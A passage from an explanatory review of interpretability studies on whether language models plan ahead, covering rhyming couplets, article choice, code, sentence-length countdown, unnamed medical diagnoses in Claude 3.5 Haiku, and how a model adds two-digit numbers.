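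The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the two larger models, a steered line diverged from the original sooner than a second attempt with random word choice did. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered and original lines and let the model finish each one with the steering still on. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. On this test, the changed words led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones.

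Maar and colleagues got a positive answer from a test that sounds almost the same. The difference is in what else the model could rely on. If R is the new rhyme family, x the first line, c the original second line without its last word and c′ the steered one, the two comparisons are roughly

Hanna and Ameisen: P(R | x, c′, steering) against P(R | x, c, steering)

Maar and colleagues: P(R | c′) against the rate expected by chance.

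Steering pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme whatever the line says, which can hide a small contribution from the line's words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prepared line leads to the new rhyme 15% of the time by itself and an unprepared line 5%. Under strong steering, both might reach 40%. The regeneration test removes the first line and the steering, so only the words of the line can favour the rhyme, and even slight preparation shows up. This makes it more sensitive than the test with steering, and also easier to pass. For example, a line that ends "in a golden" will probably produce "light", but this shows preparation over only a few words.

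Another comparison by Hanna and Ameisen is weak evidence of preparation. With the steering off, the model ended on the original rhyme almost every time when it continued from the original line, but only about 60% of the time when it continued from the steered line. The steered words may have made the original rhyme harder to reach. But the researchers had selected couplets that the model rhymed correctly, so the figure for the original lines was bound to be close to 100%. In some of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, they also found features that promoted a particular word slightly in advance, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". They regard these as possible signs of planning over a short phrase.

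Three of the groups tested Qwen3-14B, so it shows how far the studies agree. In the regeneration test, its lines favour their own rhymes above chance. Steering at the end of the first line changes its rhyme, but the model doesn't rely on the line break, and it picks up the sound only towards the end of the second line. These results are compatible. Maar and colleagues call this planning because the last few words lean towards the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen see too little preparation to call it backward planning. At most, the rhyme sound plays a weak goal-linked role over a short distance.

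The evidence is better for the two Gemma models that allow steering at the line break. In both, steering there and steering at the last word gave comparable results in the regeneration test. Maar and colleagues also examined where steered and ordinary lines diverge in four couplets by Gemma2 9B. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring", and the more likely continuation was "every trick". When the model was steered at the line break towards the rhyme in "pain", "sun and rain" became more likely. The stored sound therefore changed the word choice two words before the rhyme, and in another couplet three words before.

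Two attention heads accounted for most of this effect. Changing only their outputs, to what they would have been under steering, reproduced 59% to 93% of the shift in preference across the four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but their output usually matters only near the end of the second line. A sceptic can still describe them as fetching a sound, which other parts of the network combine with the line so far. But what they fetch helps the model choose "sun" so that the line can end in "rain", and the recalled fact in the Dallas prompt plays no such role.

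### Whether size explains the difference

Larger models generally do better on these tests, and so do instruction-tuned versions compared with base versions. Size may be part of why Haiku plans, since it is larger than most of the open models, but it can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many weights as Gemma-3-27B but makes no measurable use of the line break, while Gemma2 9B, which is much smaller than either, responds to steering there. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training sets Gemma-3-27B apart.

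The "mouse" experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extends the comparison to a newer commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. They steered only at the line break and left "grab it" alone, so the simplest form of the cue objection doesn't apply. In Jacopin's experiment on the small Gemma model, a word added at the line break appeared immediately, whereas in Opus it appeared at the end of the line. This difference would be expected if Opus stores an ending at the line break and the small model does not. However, the two experiments found their steering directions in very different ways.

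## Whether models plan outside poetry

Choosing between "a" and "an" takes a little planning, because the speaker has to know whether the next word is, say, "bookkeeper" or "accountant". That word is only one step away and affects only one earlier word, so the task is much easier than writing a couplet. It is also easier to study, because researchers don't have to judge whether a whole line leads up to its ending.

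### "An" before "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Each prompt starts with a completed example to show that the answer should be an article and a noun. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Every model produced "a" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, never produced "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights produced "an" in some of the cases that called for it, and the 14-billion model did so in more than 80% of them.

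In the 14-billion-parameter model's attribution graph, features for "accountant" are active on the word "is", before the article, and they activate features that promote "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero on prompts that each model got right. The probability of the correct article fell if it was "an" and hardly changed if it was "a". On prompts that each model got wrong, they set the same features to five times their usual value. This greatly raised the probability of "an", again with almost no effect on "a". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

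The difference is probably because "a" is much more common than "an" in English, so a model writes "a" by default. The planned noun matters when it has to override that default. A model that writes "a bookkeeper" may have chosen the article without using "bookkeeper" at all. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so they evidently have the connection from noun to article but often don't use it. When they fail to write "an", far fewer of the noun's features are active than when they succeed.

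An "accountant" feature could raise the probability of "an" by accident, because the vector it adds to the residual stream might point partly in the output direction for "an". If something else had already made both articles likely, this overlap would be enough to favor "an" without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. So the noun features seem to work mainly through later features, such as those that promote "an".

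The article task doesn't rule out that a model treats "an accountant" as one long stored word, in which case choosing "an" is no more of a plan than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with a second task, in which some animals leave and the model has to complete "Now there" with "is" or "are" and a number. The models with at least 8 billion weights always chose "is" when it was correct. The smallest ones produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. In models that succeed, features for "1" make "is" more likely, and removing or boosting them has much the same effect as in the article task.

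The reply works against the idea of a stored phrase, since no phrase contains the answer to 5 − 4. It is less effective against lookup in general. Once the model has the number, a very small table gives it the verb:

verb(5 − 4) = verb(1) = "is".

That has the same form as the Dallas example, except that the later word helps determine the earlier one, as "rabbit" does with "like a". Most of the evidence also comes from cases where the answer was 1. The interventions changed the verb only in those cases, and features for answers above 3 were rare.

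Hanna and Ameisen also ran a rough test of persistence by supplying the wrong article or verb and letting the model continue. After the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time. After the wrong verb, the small models nearly always still gave the right number, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often wrote "1" after "is" instead. A model that held the number as a goal should have kept it. The larger models seem to treat the answer more like a prediction, which they revise to fit the words already written.

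The results were weaker in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. No model produced the feminine "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few features for the planned noun were active. Results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun. In ten test sentences, swapping in the noun features from another sentence produced the other sentence's measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Direct effects accounted for roughly half of this, so some of these nouns may be close in meaning to their measure words.

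Outside such tasks, models prepare for later words less consistently. Hanna and Ameisen took features that promote a rhyme word shortly before it appears and boosted them in fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl who "saw a cat and started to follow it" instead "saw a cat in the night", and another story now included a "recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the promoted word, made sense and had new wording that led up to it.

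### Answers to questions

*What's the plan?* reports a similar experiment on the 23 open models in its rhyming study. Maar and colleagues wrote questions that suggest one of 20 nouns, such as "eye" or "heart", and made steering vectors from these questions as they had for rhymes. When they steered a question about an eye towards "heart", the model answered "heart" more often. It also wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, and this held for all 23 models.

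The steering usually worked best on the last word of the question, so it may have changed what the model took the question to be about rather than an answer it had already picked. The article would change in either case, which makes the experiment weak evidence about when the models choose their answers. It is better evidence that the noun influences the article, whenever the models choose the noun.

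Maar and colleagues also gave Gemma3 27B questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" For this question, steering at the question mark made the model begin its answer with "Now there is" in 93% of attempts and give the number as 1 in 58%. Typing "is" into the prompt without steering never produced a 1, so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. However, the effect was unusually strong for this question. Across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced a 1 only 9% of the time. When the right answer was 1, steering often changed the verb to "are" (53%) but never changed the number to 3. In those cases the vector seems to have made the verb plural without the model having planned an answer to match.

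### Choosing an article by sound

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for the link between noun and article in three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The right article depends on sound, not spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university", but a language model receives only text. They trained a classifier on the starting vectors of about 9,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agree, then tested it on exceptions like "hour". It got 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 right in the three models. When they removed the single direction the classifier had found, a new classifier could no longer tell tokens that take "a" from those that take "an".

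They then invented words. For each of 500 random vectors that resembled those of real tokens, they removed the part along the sound direction d and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z̃ + α·d.

They put the invented word into a Chinese sentence and asked each model to translate it, with the translation already begun as "I saw". As α moved from the average for consonants to the average for vowels, all three models shifted from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The models can't have stored a phrase containing a word that didn't exist until the experiment, so this result is stronger evidence against the stored-phrase objection than "there is 1".

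In the translation task, the noun is already in the prompt. To test ordinary writing, Kim and Lee trained a linear map to predict the model's final state one token later from its activations just before an article. In the later layers, the five most likely words under this prediction included the word that actually followed the article about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. Changing only the sound of the predicted word reversed up to 84–90% of the models' choices between "a" and "an", in both directions. Hanna and Ameisen probably did not see this symmetry because they deleted the noun's features, which leaves the model with its default article, whereas changing the noun's sound favors the other article.

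These models are smaller than some of the Qwen models that struggled with "an", but Kim and Lee included only sentences where the model already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. They also don't identify the circuit that makes the forecast. They do show that the article follows a rule about sounds and not a list of phrases, even if the model has to store the sound of each familiar word. They found a similar forecast in Italian and French. But the rule is narrow in another way. When they asked the models outright whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound, changing d had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answer.

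### A comma that prepares for an index

Code offers longer dependencies, because an early symbol can commit the programmer to something several symbols later. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, the small model that improvised its couplet about the carrot, on short Python problems. They analysed 60 that the instruction-tuned version solves.

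One asks for a function that sorts a list of school subjects by mark. Each entry is a pair, such as ('English', 88), and the model wrote

sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])

Python counts from zero, so x[1] means the second item in each pair, the mark. After "sorted(marks", the model could have closed the bracket, but then the program would have sorted the subjects by name. The comma lets the model add the instruction that ends in the index "1", eight tokens later. Nainani and colleagues found features on the word "sorted" that promote "1". When they subtracted these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it never wrote the "1" and the program failed its test. By their two criteria, the model had planned the "1".

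This case is open to doubt because the earliest of these features is in the model's first layer, where information has passed between words only once. The model seems unlikely to have worked out which item to sort by that early. The feature may respond to the word "sorted" itself and promote "1" because the two often occur together in code. The steering test does not rule this out. It requires the next token and at least one later token to change and the "1" to disappear, and anything that makes the model close the bracket early is likely to do all of that.

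The method classified 13 of the 60 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. Sometimes steering turned the output into nonsense, or the supposedly planned token was already in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues found no rule that predicts which strategy the model uses, and the model can switch between them from one token to the next in the same program.

The base version of the model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, features for a symbol from the right formula competed with features for a minus sign from a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features led the model to produce the right formula. If these features represent plans, the base model has plans too but is worse at choosing between them.

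### Counting down to the end of a sentence

The planned outcome can also be a sentence's length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When the requested length was 10 words or fewer, the sentences were almost always exactly that length. At 24 words, the typical error was still under four words.

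The researchers copied activations from a request for a shorter sentence into a request for a longer one to find where the model keeps the target length. Copying them at the token "-word" made the model ready to write "telescope" at the shorter length, but only between about layer 4 and layer 18. At layer 18, three attention heads read the length from that token. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end, so their combined output grows as the end approaches. The heads compare the target length with the current position in the sentence. Each length and each position has its own direction, and the two directions usually match most closely when the position equals the target.

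The same heads serve other tasks. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted a third of the same length, and it stored the length at each string's closing mark. Copying in activations from shorter strings made the model predict a shorter third string. Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output suggested an approaching end. They found the last words of tweets quoted in news articles, the ends of DNA sequences, cells in text tables and lines of haiku. They only observed the heads' activity in these examples and did not intervene on it. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same arrangement of lengths and positions to determine where to break lines in fixed-width text.

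This is the best evidence so far of a single mechanism that works towards an outcome in many tasks, but the outcome is only a stopping point. For the copying experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues chose pairs of requests for which the model wrote the same words up to the shorter length. That was a sensible way to isolate timing, but it means the experiment can't show whether the earlier words prepare for "telescope". In couplets, a version of the same Llama model made no measurable use of the line break, so a model can evidently time its ending well without settling early on how it will end.

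### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared how far ahead models plan on different tasks. They trained small models from scratch, compressed the internal activity into short codes and measured how much information the code for the prompt carried about the model's state at each later token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, that information had dropped to about a fifth by the tenth token.

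It lasted longer when the model had to find a route between two points on a map. The prompt listed the links between points in random order, and the model wrote out the points to pass through. On short routes, the model's activity before the answer revealed more about the second intermediate point than about the first. The model may work backwards from the destination, or the second point may just be easier to determine from the list.

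Each map had two correct routes and a false one, with no intermediate points in common. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the cases that the model solved and compared what its activity revealed about the correct route it didn't use with what it revealed about the false one:

I(activity; unused correct route) / I(activity; false route).

A ratio above 1 means the activity carries more information about the unused correct route. With ordinary training, the ratio was 7.60 for short routes and 1.45 for long ones. So the activity still represents the unused route, at least in the sense that someone could decode the route from it.

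It is unclear whether the model considers that route, because the prompt already determines both correct routes and the model has to separate them from the false one to solve the problem. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, warns that a decoder can also reconstruct an unchosen option from the chosen one by elimination. In a test designed to block some of these shortcuts, decoding was 52.1% accurate, indistinguishable from guessing between two options. Sion doesn't take this as proof that models lack representations of unchosen options. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Haiku are better evidence that a model considers alternatives, because suppressing one led the model to use the other.

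A similar caution applies to claims that models plan far ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes on the activity of four larger models to predict the kinds of events coming up in a story, such as a change in a relationship. The probes did better than guesses based on how common each kind is, up to at least four events ahead. But predictors that saw only the story's text did worse than the probes only on the next event. The models' activity may therefore contain little information about later events that an attentive reader couldn't guess from the text.

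### One mechanism or many

Hanna and Ameisen expect models to have "piecemeal planning abilities". They argue that training favours whatever reduces errors most, so a small model may learn to prepare for nouns, which are common, but not for rhymes. Findings from other groups mostly fit this view. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme to the end of a line contribute little when the model answers a question, and a different head seems to matter there. The countdown heads are shared across tasks, but they control when a sequence ends, not what leads up to it.

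The recurring pattern is that features for a later word activate features for an earlier word that suits it. If a single mechanism produced this pattern everywhere, a representation fed into it would act as a goal in any task, and evidence from couplets would also be evidence about code. If there are many separate mechanisms, a defender of goal-linked roles has to establish them for each task. A feature also has such a role only in certain settings. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted features for nouns like "accountant" in children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but much less often put "a" or "an" in front of it.

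Separate mechanisms for separate tasks are not necessarily lookup tables, because a mechanism can serve only one task and still be general within it. The comma in the sort call may come from a lookup table, but the article rule is harder to explain that way because it also works for words that no model has seen before. For articles, the evidence supports a narrow goal-linked role, in which the sound of the next word determines the article before it.

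## Whether an unnamed diagnosis weighs evidence or matches a pattern

When Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests a question for a patient, its features for a disease seem to act as an intermediate step, as "Texas" does in the Dallas example, because the prompt describes the disease's signs without naming it. But this prompt contains several clues, which could point to more than one disease. A doctor would compare the possibilities and ask the question that best distinguishes them. A model could produce a sensible question with less computation by choosing the disease that best matches the clues and naming another of its symptoms.

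### From symptoms to a question

The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The prompt asked which one other symptom to check for. Haiku's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia.

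Lindsey and colleagues found several active features related to preeclampsia. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, others to discussions of its symptoms or to any text about the condition. In the attribution graph, features for the pregnancy, pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results activate this group. The group then activates features for further signs of preeclampsia, including the two in Haiku's most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, such as an inflamed gallbladder, are also active. Those disorders would explain the pain and the liver results, but not the blood pressure.

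When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off. The model's most likely answer became a question about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

Queloz and Beckmann use this case to contrast two routes to the answer. A model that parrots medical text would go straight from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances", whereas a model with some grasp of the case would go by way of the disease. The inhibition experiment is good evidence for the route through the disease, but that route could still consist of two lookups:

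diagnosis: pregnancy, high blood pressure, … → preeclampsia

sign: preeclampsia → visual disturbances

On this reading, inhibiting preeclampsia makes the first table return its next best match, gallbladder disease, and the second table then returns a sign of that disease. Replacing Texas with California in the Dallas case had the same kind of effect. Anyone who claims that the diagnosis involves more than the Dallas case needs evidence that the model weighs the clues or compares the diseases.

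### How much each clue counts

The pregnancy features are by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. The other clues' features contribute more weakly.

Adding up unequal inputs can amount to weighing evidence in a strict sense. If the findings s₁, s₂ and so on are independent of one another among people with disease D, and also among people without it, then

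log odds(D, given the findings) = log odds(D) + Σ log [P(sᵢ | D) / P(sᵢ | not D)].

Each finding adds a fixed amount, which is large if the finding is much more common with the disease than without it. A feature whose input weights matched these amounts would weigh the evidence correctly, even though each weight by itself is just a stored association.

Haiku's ordering of the clues is reasonable by this standard. Preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy or shortly after birth, so pregnancy sharply separates these patients from the general population. But a model that had merely learned which words appear near "preeclampsia" would probably also give pregnancy the most weight. Changing the stage of pregnancy in the prompt could distinguish these explanations. Preeclampsia is rare before 20 weeks, so if the patient were 12 weeks pregnant, a model that weighs evidence should rate it much less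 likely, while the rating from a model that responds to the topic of pregnancy should hardly change. Lindsey and colleagues report the inputs only for the original prompt.

The outputs of other models show some evidence of weighing. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models findings from real case reports, one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or pick one of ten diagnoses, and the researchers separately measured the probability it gave each diagnosis. For 318 cases, they also wrote weak and strong versions of a misleading finding. The strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis more than the weak one did, as it would if the models were weighing evidence.

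Feng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the findings mattered, because the sum above is the same in any order. When they shuffled the findings before the decisive one, the probabilities at that point were nearly the same. But this comparison covers only the runs in which the model was still waiting in both orders. Over all the cases, shuffling changed the final outcome 29% to 53% of the time, which is mainly a sign that when the models stop depends on more than the evidence. These models may well combine findings into something like a running total, but Feng and colleagues didn't look for the features that would hold it.

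### A likely symptom or an informative one

A model could weigh the clues well and still choose its next question by association. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) describes a doctor's view of a case as a set of probabilities over the plausible diagnoses, and the doctor's questions as ways to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. By that standard, a good question is one whose answer would change the probabilities. Asking about the symptom most typical of the leading diagnosis may be a poor choice, because a rival disease may cause that symptom just as often.

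Suppose, with invented numbers, that disease D1 has a probability of 0.7 and D2 a probability of 0.3. Symptom A occurs in 60% of patients with D1 and 55% of those with D2. Symptom B occurs in 40% and 5%. A model that asks about the most common symptom of the leading diagnosis will choose A. But if the patient has symptom B, the probability of D1 becomes

(0.7 × 0.40) / (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.28 / 0.295 ≈ 95%.

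The value of a question is the amount by which its answer reduces uncertainty on average:

gain = H(D) − [P(yes) · H(D | yes) + P(no) · H(D | no)],

where H is entropy, measured in bits.

| | Symptom A | Symptom B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of D1 if the patient has it | 72% | 95% |
| Probability of D1 if the patient does not | 67% | 60% |
| Average gain from asking | 0.002 bits | 0.110 bits |

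Asking about B is worth about 70 times as much. *MedClarify* (2026), a system for asking patients follow-up questions, applies this idea. For each candidate question, a language model lists diagnoses twice, once assuming the patient answers yes and once assuming no. The system then asks the question with the largest expected gain.

Gain isn't a perfect standard either. In the example, D1 remains the more likely disease whatever the patient answers, so neither question would change a doctor's best guess. Question B would still matter to a doctor who tests for D2 whenever its probability exceeds 35%, because a "no" raises that probability to 40%. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), which describes another questioning system, compared its method with one that always asks the question with the largest immediate gain. The simpler method did worse in six of eight comparisons, and the paper's explanation is that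 the best next question need not begin the best series of questions. Still, any method that accounts for the value of an answer has to consider the rival disease, which choosing questions by their association with the leading diagnosis doesn't do.

Many models might use a cruder rule that does involve the rival disease. Each candidate disease could raise the probability of its own symptoms in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that disease, and the model would choose the symptom with the highest total. In the example, A would get 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.585 and B only 0.295. This rule favours the symptoms that the diseases share, which are the least useful to ask about.

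### Why the published cases don't decide it

"Visual disturbances" is a good answer by all these standards. It is a well-known sign of preeclampsia and not a typical sign of gallbladder disease, so a model would choose it whether it compared the two or never considered the gallbladder. The active gallbladder features show that Haiku represented a rival diagnosis, but not that the rival affected the question. In Lindsey and colleagues' account, the rival influences the answer only after the researchers have suppressed the model's representation of preeclampsia. If the model were comparing the two conditions, one would expect the gallbladder features to make it less likely to ask about symptoms that both cause, such as vomiting, but the published account describes no such effect.

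Lindsey and colleagues also built graphs for three other patients, but they report no interventions on them.

In one case, a 35-year-old woman had a sudden, severe headache that began at the gym, and Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness. Features for headaches activate features for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and these promote "neck". The haemorrhage features also help activate features for symptoms of meningitis, although meningitis isn't very likely here. This looks more like association through a symptom both conditions cause, a stiff neck, than a comparison of competing explanations, in which support for one disease would normally count against the other.

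The second patient, a 24-year-old woman, had a severe headache, confusion, a fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Haiku suggested asking about a rash, then wrote that this would help differentiate meningitis from other causes. The graph contains a simpler path, in which features for a stiff or painful neck activate features for meningitis, which promote "rash". Lindsey and colleagues mention no rival diagnosis. They warn elsewhere in the paper that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents what happened inside it, so Haiku's explanation is weak evidence that it compared diagnoses.

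In the heart case, a 45-year-old man had been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swelled by evening. The swelling and breathlessness activate features for heart failure, and these activate features for coughing, another of its symptoms. But Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to separate heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart that more typically causes severe chest pain. Features for acute coronary syndrome were active and promoted "chest", though they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt.

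So Haiku did not simply choose a symptom typical of the best-supported disease. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't tell from the graph whether the model reasoned about how likely chest pain would be under each diagnosis, or whether it mattered that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening. The graph also fits the cruder rule, since the features for heart failure, acute coronary syndrome and heart symptoms in general all raise the probability of "chest". To compare the two diseases, the model would have to treat them differently, but here their contributions seem to add up.

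### An experiment that would separate them

The preeclampsia prompt could support a better test with a different rival. Migraine often causes visual disturbances but does not cause protein in the urine. Researchers could suppress the gallbladder features, add features for migraine, and hold the preeclampsia features at their original level so that the leading diagnosis stays the same. The possible strategies then predict different things:

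| How the model chooses its question | Effect of making migraine the rival |
|---|---|
| By association with the leading diagnosis | "Visual disturbances" stays about as likely |
| By adding up the symptoms of every suspected disease | "Visual disturbances" becomes more likely |
| By comparing the diseases | "Proteinuria" gains on "visual disturbances" |

One prompt would not be enough, because migraine features might have odd effects when the prompt describes a patient with such high blood pressure. The researchers would need many pairs of diseases and, as a control, features for diseases that cause neither symptom.

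Lookup could still explain a positive result. Medical textbooks list the signs that distinguish commonly confused diseases, so a model might store a question for each pair. With 1,000 diseases there are 499,500 pairs, which is too many for textbooks to cover but perhaps not too many for a large model to store. To rule this out, researchers could describe two made-up diseases in the prompt, using the symptom rates from the D1 and D2 example. A model that compared them should ask about B. If suppressing its features for D2 then made it ask about A instead, D2 would have affected the choice, and a stored question could not explain this because the diseases are made up.

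### Medical features in other models

No published study seems to have run an experiment like this. In the study closest to the Haiku work, *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and for a version of it with extra medical training. They found both pattern matching and multi-hop reasoning in each model, with more correct reasoning after the medical training. But multi-hop reasoning here means going from symptoms to answer through intermediate steps, as the preeclampsia route does, and a model can take several steps without comparing anything.

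Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, tested for causal effects in 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion weights. They took hospital discharge notes that professional coders had assigned to one of 17 broad categories, such as circulatory or digestive diseases. They computed a direction for each category from the features that distinguished its notes from the rest, then added that direction to the model's activations while it was choosing a note's category from a list. The probability of the correct category rose in every model, by as much as 7.8 percentage points, but by less than one point in four of the six Gemma models. When three of the models wrote diagnoses freely, steering towards the right category produced one or two more correct diagnoses per hundred, and steering towards a wrong category made the results worse.

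This is evidence that models use representations of disease categories when they classify a note, but it is little evidence about whether they weigh the findings in it. The notes included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so the models often didn't need to infer it. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because the list of answers gave several categories the wrong code numbers. For example, the range for respiratory diseases was printed beside the circulatory category. The categories are also too broad for the comparisons a doctor makes. Heart failure and acute coronary syndrome are both circulatory diseases, so steering by category could not test whether a model distinguishes them.

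In a study cited by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) altered cancer cases in 355 ways and gave them to GPT-5 and two medical models to study variability in clinical reasoning. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted the models' accuracy at determining a cancer's stage by over 50%. The models also sometimes gave a definite stage when the case didn't contain enough information for one. Neither should happen if the clinical evidence alone determines the answer. Modi and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into features. In MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, the most active features mainly encoded which words were present, and the less active ones encoded what the words meant in context. That could help explain why wording matters so much. However, their experiments with these differences concerned retrieval,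 and they didn't change one diagnosis to see what happened to another.

Two further studies address related questions. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, patched activations between prompts with different one-word answers, such as "angina" and "pneumonia", to find the layers where five models process medical knowledge. This can show where a model decides on a diagnosis but not how it combines the evidence for it. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) looked for the features through which a user's wrong hint influences MedGemma's answer, and found the effect spread widely through the model. A test of whether a model weighs evidence would have to keep such hints out of the prompt.

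### How well models choose their questions

Nobody has tested for the comparison inside a model, so the best available evidence of whether models make it is the questions they ask. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had GPT-5.5 request information about 181 cases. After three requests, it diagnosed 33.1% of them correctly. The model then saw each completed case, without the diagnosis, and picked the facts it considered most useful. From the top three facts alone, it diagnosed 73.5% correctly.

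The model therefore recognises useful evidence much better than it requests it. Some of the gap arose because many requests repeated earlier ones or were for information that the case didn't contain, so three requests produced only about two new facts. But when Ling limited the hindsight version to the same number of facts, it still reached 63.0%. In a separate set of 120 cases, choosing requests from a fixed menu instead of writing them freely made no difference either, with 31.7% correct both ways.

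Even a perfect questioner would fall short of the hindsight figure, though, because hindsight reveals which tests had striking results. A fairer comparison would be with the question that had the highest expected value given what the model knew at the time, but Ling doesn't calculate this.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in which the models had to request test results. It scored the diagnosis separately from the reasoning about alternative diagnoses. The average score was 66.6% for the diagnosis and 43.6% for the reasoning about alternatives, which was the weakest part for every model. These cases are much harder than Haiku's textbook patient, and the scores measure what the models wrote, not their internal features. Still, they show that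 a model can often name the right disease without explaining well why it isn't another one, so Haiku's correct question about preeclampsia is little reason to assume that it compared that diagnosis with any other.

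## Whether the model computes a sum or looks it up

Addition is easier to study than diagnosis because every question has one right answer and researchers can test every small sum. But a large model could store every two-digit sum, so a correct answer to 36 + 59 is little evidence of how the model got it. Lindsey and colleagues looked at which features lead to that answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found neither a stored entry for the whole sum nor the method taught in school.

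### Two paths to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in this format and recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign. They displayed the results in an operand plot, a square grid with the first number along one side, the second along the other, and a mark wherever the feature is active. The plot is a complete record of the feature's behaviour for these sums, so the labels are better supported than a label like "planned word".

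| Feature | Shape in the operand plot |
|---|---|
| First number near 36, second near 60 | A single patch |
| Sum near 92 | A diagonal band, because the sum stays the same along a diagonal |
| One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | Isolated dots at regular intervals, 200 in all |
| Sum ends in 5 | Thin diagonal lines, ten apart |

The attribution graph contains a rough path and an exact path. On the rough path, features for adding something near 57 activate the feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which activates "sum near 92". On the exact path, features for a number ending in 9 lead to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates "sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths raise the probability of 95. A third path of intermediate precision helps narrow down the total.

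Lindsey and colleagues call the middle features on each path lookup table features, since they turn a property of the two inputs into a property of the sum. The name makes them sound like evidence for the sceptic, but a network of this kind needs some such step whatever method it uses. A feature adds a contribution u(a) from the first number to a contribution v(b) from the second, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. For any such feature,

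[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two problems use the same four contributions and their totals can't both fall below the threshold. No single feature of this kind can therefore recognise "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Other features have to respond to particular combinations first.

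Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. When the researchers inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, activity on the exact path collapsed, but the "sum near 92" features stayed mostly active. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the size of the original total. This pattern isn't reliable, because inhibiting the features for the 9 produced 91, though 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Inhibiting the rough features on the inputs weakened the rough path but didn't affect the exact one. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, which is apparently as precisely as the remaining paths can locate the total.

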